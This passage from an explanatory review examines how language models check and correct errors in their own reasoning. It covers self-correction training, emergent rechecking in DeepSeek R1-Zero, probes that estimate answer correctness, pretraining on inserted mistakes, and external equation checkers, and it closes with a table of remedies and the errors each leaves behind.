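| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
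| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

After training, the second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The trained model still corrected only about one in seven of its wrong answers. It had learned to leave right answers alone much better than to fix wrong ones, which is roughly what the calibration account would predict from better confidence estimates.

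As training on a fixed set of examples went on, the model got better at correcting the mistakes in those examples but worse at correcting the ones it now made itself. The same problem may affect any remedy that developers build from planted errors.

In one published example, a trained model corrected its own arithmetic when finding the remainder of 4 × 6 × 8 divided by 7. It correctly multiplied the numbers to get 192 but gave the remainder as 1 instead of 3. On its second attempt, it first replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, so it only had to divide 24 by 7. This easier calculation gave it the correct answer, but it never mentioned its earlier mistake.

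### Checking that nobody asked for

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to check its work without being rewarded specifically for checking. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model trained from a base model without any examples of reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded it only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point. Its accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

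The result fits the hypothesis that models rarely check their work because people rarely write their checks down. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking, since the same rewards could have made the model better at solving problems the first time.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models. They identified where the model first reached an answer and counted everything after that as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

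These figures understate the benefit of checking, because most first answers were already right and needed no correction. If a model's first answers are right 85% of the time and its final answers 88%, the gain of three answers in a hundred equals a fifth of the fifteen that were wrong at first.

Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on chains of thought cut off after the first answer or after the sixth. Training on the longer examples made the models about four points more accurate. Almost all of this gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, and later reflection contributed 0.3. The extra checking in the examples mainly reduced the number of errors the models made and had little effect on how many they caught afterwards.

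### Checks made along the way

A model can also check a step before it has any answer, and *First Try Matters* would count any benefit from this as a better first try. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for such checks in 1,260 responses that five open models gave to competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. The reasoning models checked individual steps about 19 times per response and a finished answer about six times.

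When a model explicitly corrected a step, the replacement was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. The replacements were also more likely to lead to a correct final answer. So checking along the way helps, although models often "corrected" steps that were already right. Another model judged the steps, so some of the originals it marked as right may have contained errors it missed.

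Expressions of doubt in the models' output also gave some indication of whether a step was correct. Steps with favourable comments were correct 78% of the time, compared with 46% for steps with critical ones. But discarding every criticised step would remove nearly as many correct steps as incorrect ones.

Most wrong steps did not lead to a wrong final answer, mainly because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Only 14.4% did, so an error in the middle of a chain of thought is a poor predictor of an error in the answer.

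Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, also examined rechecking and found it wasteful. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks in their sample of mathematical reasoning only confirmed an earlier result, and models reflected most on the easiest set of problems. When software predicted that a recheck would be unnecessary and prompted the model to move on, the model used up to 20.3% fewer tokens and was about as accurate as before. Still, a check that finds a mistake one time in ten may be well worth making if mistakes have serious consequences.

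*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) is more negative. It reports that changes of approach midway through a chain of thought are rare and generally go with lower accuracy. A model is presumably more likely to change its approach when the current one is already failing, so this doesn't show that the changes caused the lower accuracy.

### A signal that says when to stop

Models may recheck so indiscriminately because they don't use the information they have about whether an answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A chain of thought often reaches several answers, separated by words such as "wait" or "alternatively". The probes used the hidden state at the end of each stretch of reasoning to estimate the probability that its answer was right.

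The probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.7 on most tests and above 0.9 on one. They were well calibrated, usually with an expected calibration error of 0.1 or less. They could also predict, to some extent, whether an answer would be correct before the model wrote it. A probe trained on an ordinary Llama model did much worse than one trained on the reasoning version of the same model, so training on long chains of thought may strengthen the signal.

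The reasoning models didn't fully use the information in their hidden states about whether their answers were right. On a set of mathematics problems, one model kept checking answers that the probe already rated as probably right. When Zhang and colleagues stopped it as soon as the probe gave its current answer at least an 85% chance of being right, it wrote 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy hardly changed (88.2% instead of 88.6%).

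This is a failure of control, but an unusual case for the self-monitoring account, because the model checks too much rather than too little. The experiment saved effort but did not correct any errors. The probe may also have responded partly to the problem's difficulty, as other probes do, and a probe trained on school mathematics did little better than guessing on logic puzzles.

### Practising on corrected mistakes

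Reward training begins with a model that has already learned from ordinary text, whose writers usually delete the mistakes they notice. In the second instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if the pretraining text contained mistakes and their corrections. They used a program to write millions of school-style problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. To rule out arithmetic errors, they used only small whole numbers that wrap around at 23, as the hours on a clock do at 12.

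The first models were trained only on correct solutions. Their typical mistake was to start calculating a quantity before they had calculated the others it depended on. A probe of a model's internal state could tell with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity was ready to be calculated. Just after a model had named the wrong quantity, however, the probe detected the mistake only about 60% of the time. The internal state therefore often contained a sign of the error, but in the remaining cases it apparently represented the quantity as ready.

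Ye and colleagues then had software delete the sentence whenever the probe detected a mistake, so that the model could try again. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector helped far more, so most of the remaining failures came from mistakes the probe missed. The model could often find a valid step when it got another chance.

Training on corrections worked much better. The researchers inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed by a "go back" marker and the right step. Models pretrained on this text reached up to 95% on the same problems, even though they were trained on fewer problems in total. The inserted errors also didn't lead the models to make many errors of their own. When a fifth of the steps in training were wrong, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem.

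The improvement could come from the model repairing its mistakes or from choosing better steps in the first place, because it can also learn from the inserted mistakes which steps to avoid. Even 0.3 repairs per problem could account for a large part of the improvement.

It mattered when a model was trained to correct errors. Fine-tuning only a small set of added numbers could not teach correction to a model that had seen only error-free text. Full retraining could, but it took about as much compute as pretraining. This seems to conflict with Tsui's success in teaching Llama to correct itself from about 5,000 examples. But Llama's pretraining text must have included some corrections, so Tsui may have strengthened an existing ability that Ye and colleagues' models lacked.

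Some of the mistakes began before the model wrote anything. The preceding instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that a probe could predict certain errors from the model's hidden states before it wrote the first step of the solution. Bad luck in sampling can't explain those errors, and resampling one sentence is unlikely to fix a faulty plan.

### When the second attempt repeats the first

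*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight leading models on a task with clear rules but no single right answer. Every model had to write four short trick questions, each with one correct answer and a tempting wrong one, without copying known examples. Only 23% of the first attempts were valid. The models then explained what had gone wrong and tried again, which raised the share to 44%.

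In 85% of the cases where a new attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first attempt. Models marketed for their reasoning had no advantage. Weatherhead and colleagues infer that the successes were mostly due to chance. Some repetition is inevitable if one kind of fault is much more common than the others, and the automatic graders agreed only moderately with people. Still, the statistical account would predict this repetition, since explaining a mistake doesn't remove whatever made the model likely to write it.

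### Checks from outside the model

A separate program can check a model's arithmetic without sharing the model's tendency to make errors. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, connected three open models to software that evaluates equations. While the model writes, the software compares the two sides of each finished equation, which takes about 25 milliseconds. If they differ, it deletes whatever the model wrote after the false equation and adds a remark such as "Wait, the line above is not correct", along with the two values, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

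The researchers tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five tries at each.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points for answers that contained a detectable false equation and did not change for the rest. The checks therefore supplied information that the models had lacked or not used. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems it had previously solved on some tries but not all. This suggests the checks mostly caught occasional slips and helped less with repeated failures.

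Even so, the software interrupted more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers but eliminated only 15% of its wrong ones. Many interrupted answers would have been correct without the interruption, and in many others the model failed to correct its error. Part of the gain may come from the word "Wait", which prompts corrections by itself.

The same kind of software could catch GPT-4's line 2.25 − 2 = 1.25, because the two sides are unequal. It could not check a bare "724" with no equation beside it. Elimelech and colleagues also point out that the software misses a misread question, a wrong strategy and a correct calculation from a false premise. Similarly, in the list of checks in *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), a program can take over many of the checks on equations, but only some of the checks on units and on whether the answer used every condition in the question. When a model checks its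 own answer to a common-sense question, it can replace a right answer with a wrong one that sounds plausible.

A calculator prevents arithmetic errors rather than catching them, as long as the model uses it and copies the result correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't always do both.

A second model can check kinds of text that a program can't, but it may share the first model's errors. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to school mathematics problems. After two rounds, or nine responses in all, the copies were right 83.0% of the time. A simple majority vote among nine separate answers was right 88.2% of the time, so the debate gave no benefit beyond that of extra attempts. Tyen and colleagues had more success with a small model trained only to find mistakes, which beat a much larger general model on four of the five tasks but was still too inaccurate to make the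 repairs worthwhile. Models from different companies are a better choice than copies, though in *Humanity's First Exam* they also tended to fail on the same prompts.

### What each remedy leaves behind

The table applies these results to elementary errors. The entries for training on corrections and for using a second model are the least certain because the experiments used small or old models.

| Remedy | Errors it can remove | Errors that remain |
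|---|---|---|
| A request to check again | Occasional slips | Answers the model repeats, plus right answers that it spoils |
| Training to reason before answering | Miscounted letters, lost carries, hasty first answers | Misread pictures and numbers written without any working |
| Pretraining on corrected mistakes | Steps taken too early | Unknown for sums, which the experiment made trivial |
| A program that checks equations | False equations in the working | Misread questions and answers given without working |
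| A calculator or code | Nearly all errors in sums | Sums the model does in its head, or copies wrongly |
| A second model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors that both models make |

Reasoning before answering has probably removed more elementary errors from the models people use than any other method, since it needs no outside software and works on many kinds of question. But in *Humanity's First Exam* it hardly helped models count objects in pictures, and training models to reason can make them less likely to respond that a question has no answer.

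The 2026 studies of checking used open models well behind the leading ones, and mostly tested them on problems much harder than elementary sums. When a model like GPT-6.2 Astra gets an easy question wrong, which is rare, it mostly repeats the error, so another attempt by the same method is unlikely to help. A tool or a differently trained checker is more likely to help, if something prompts the model to use it on a question that looks easy.
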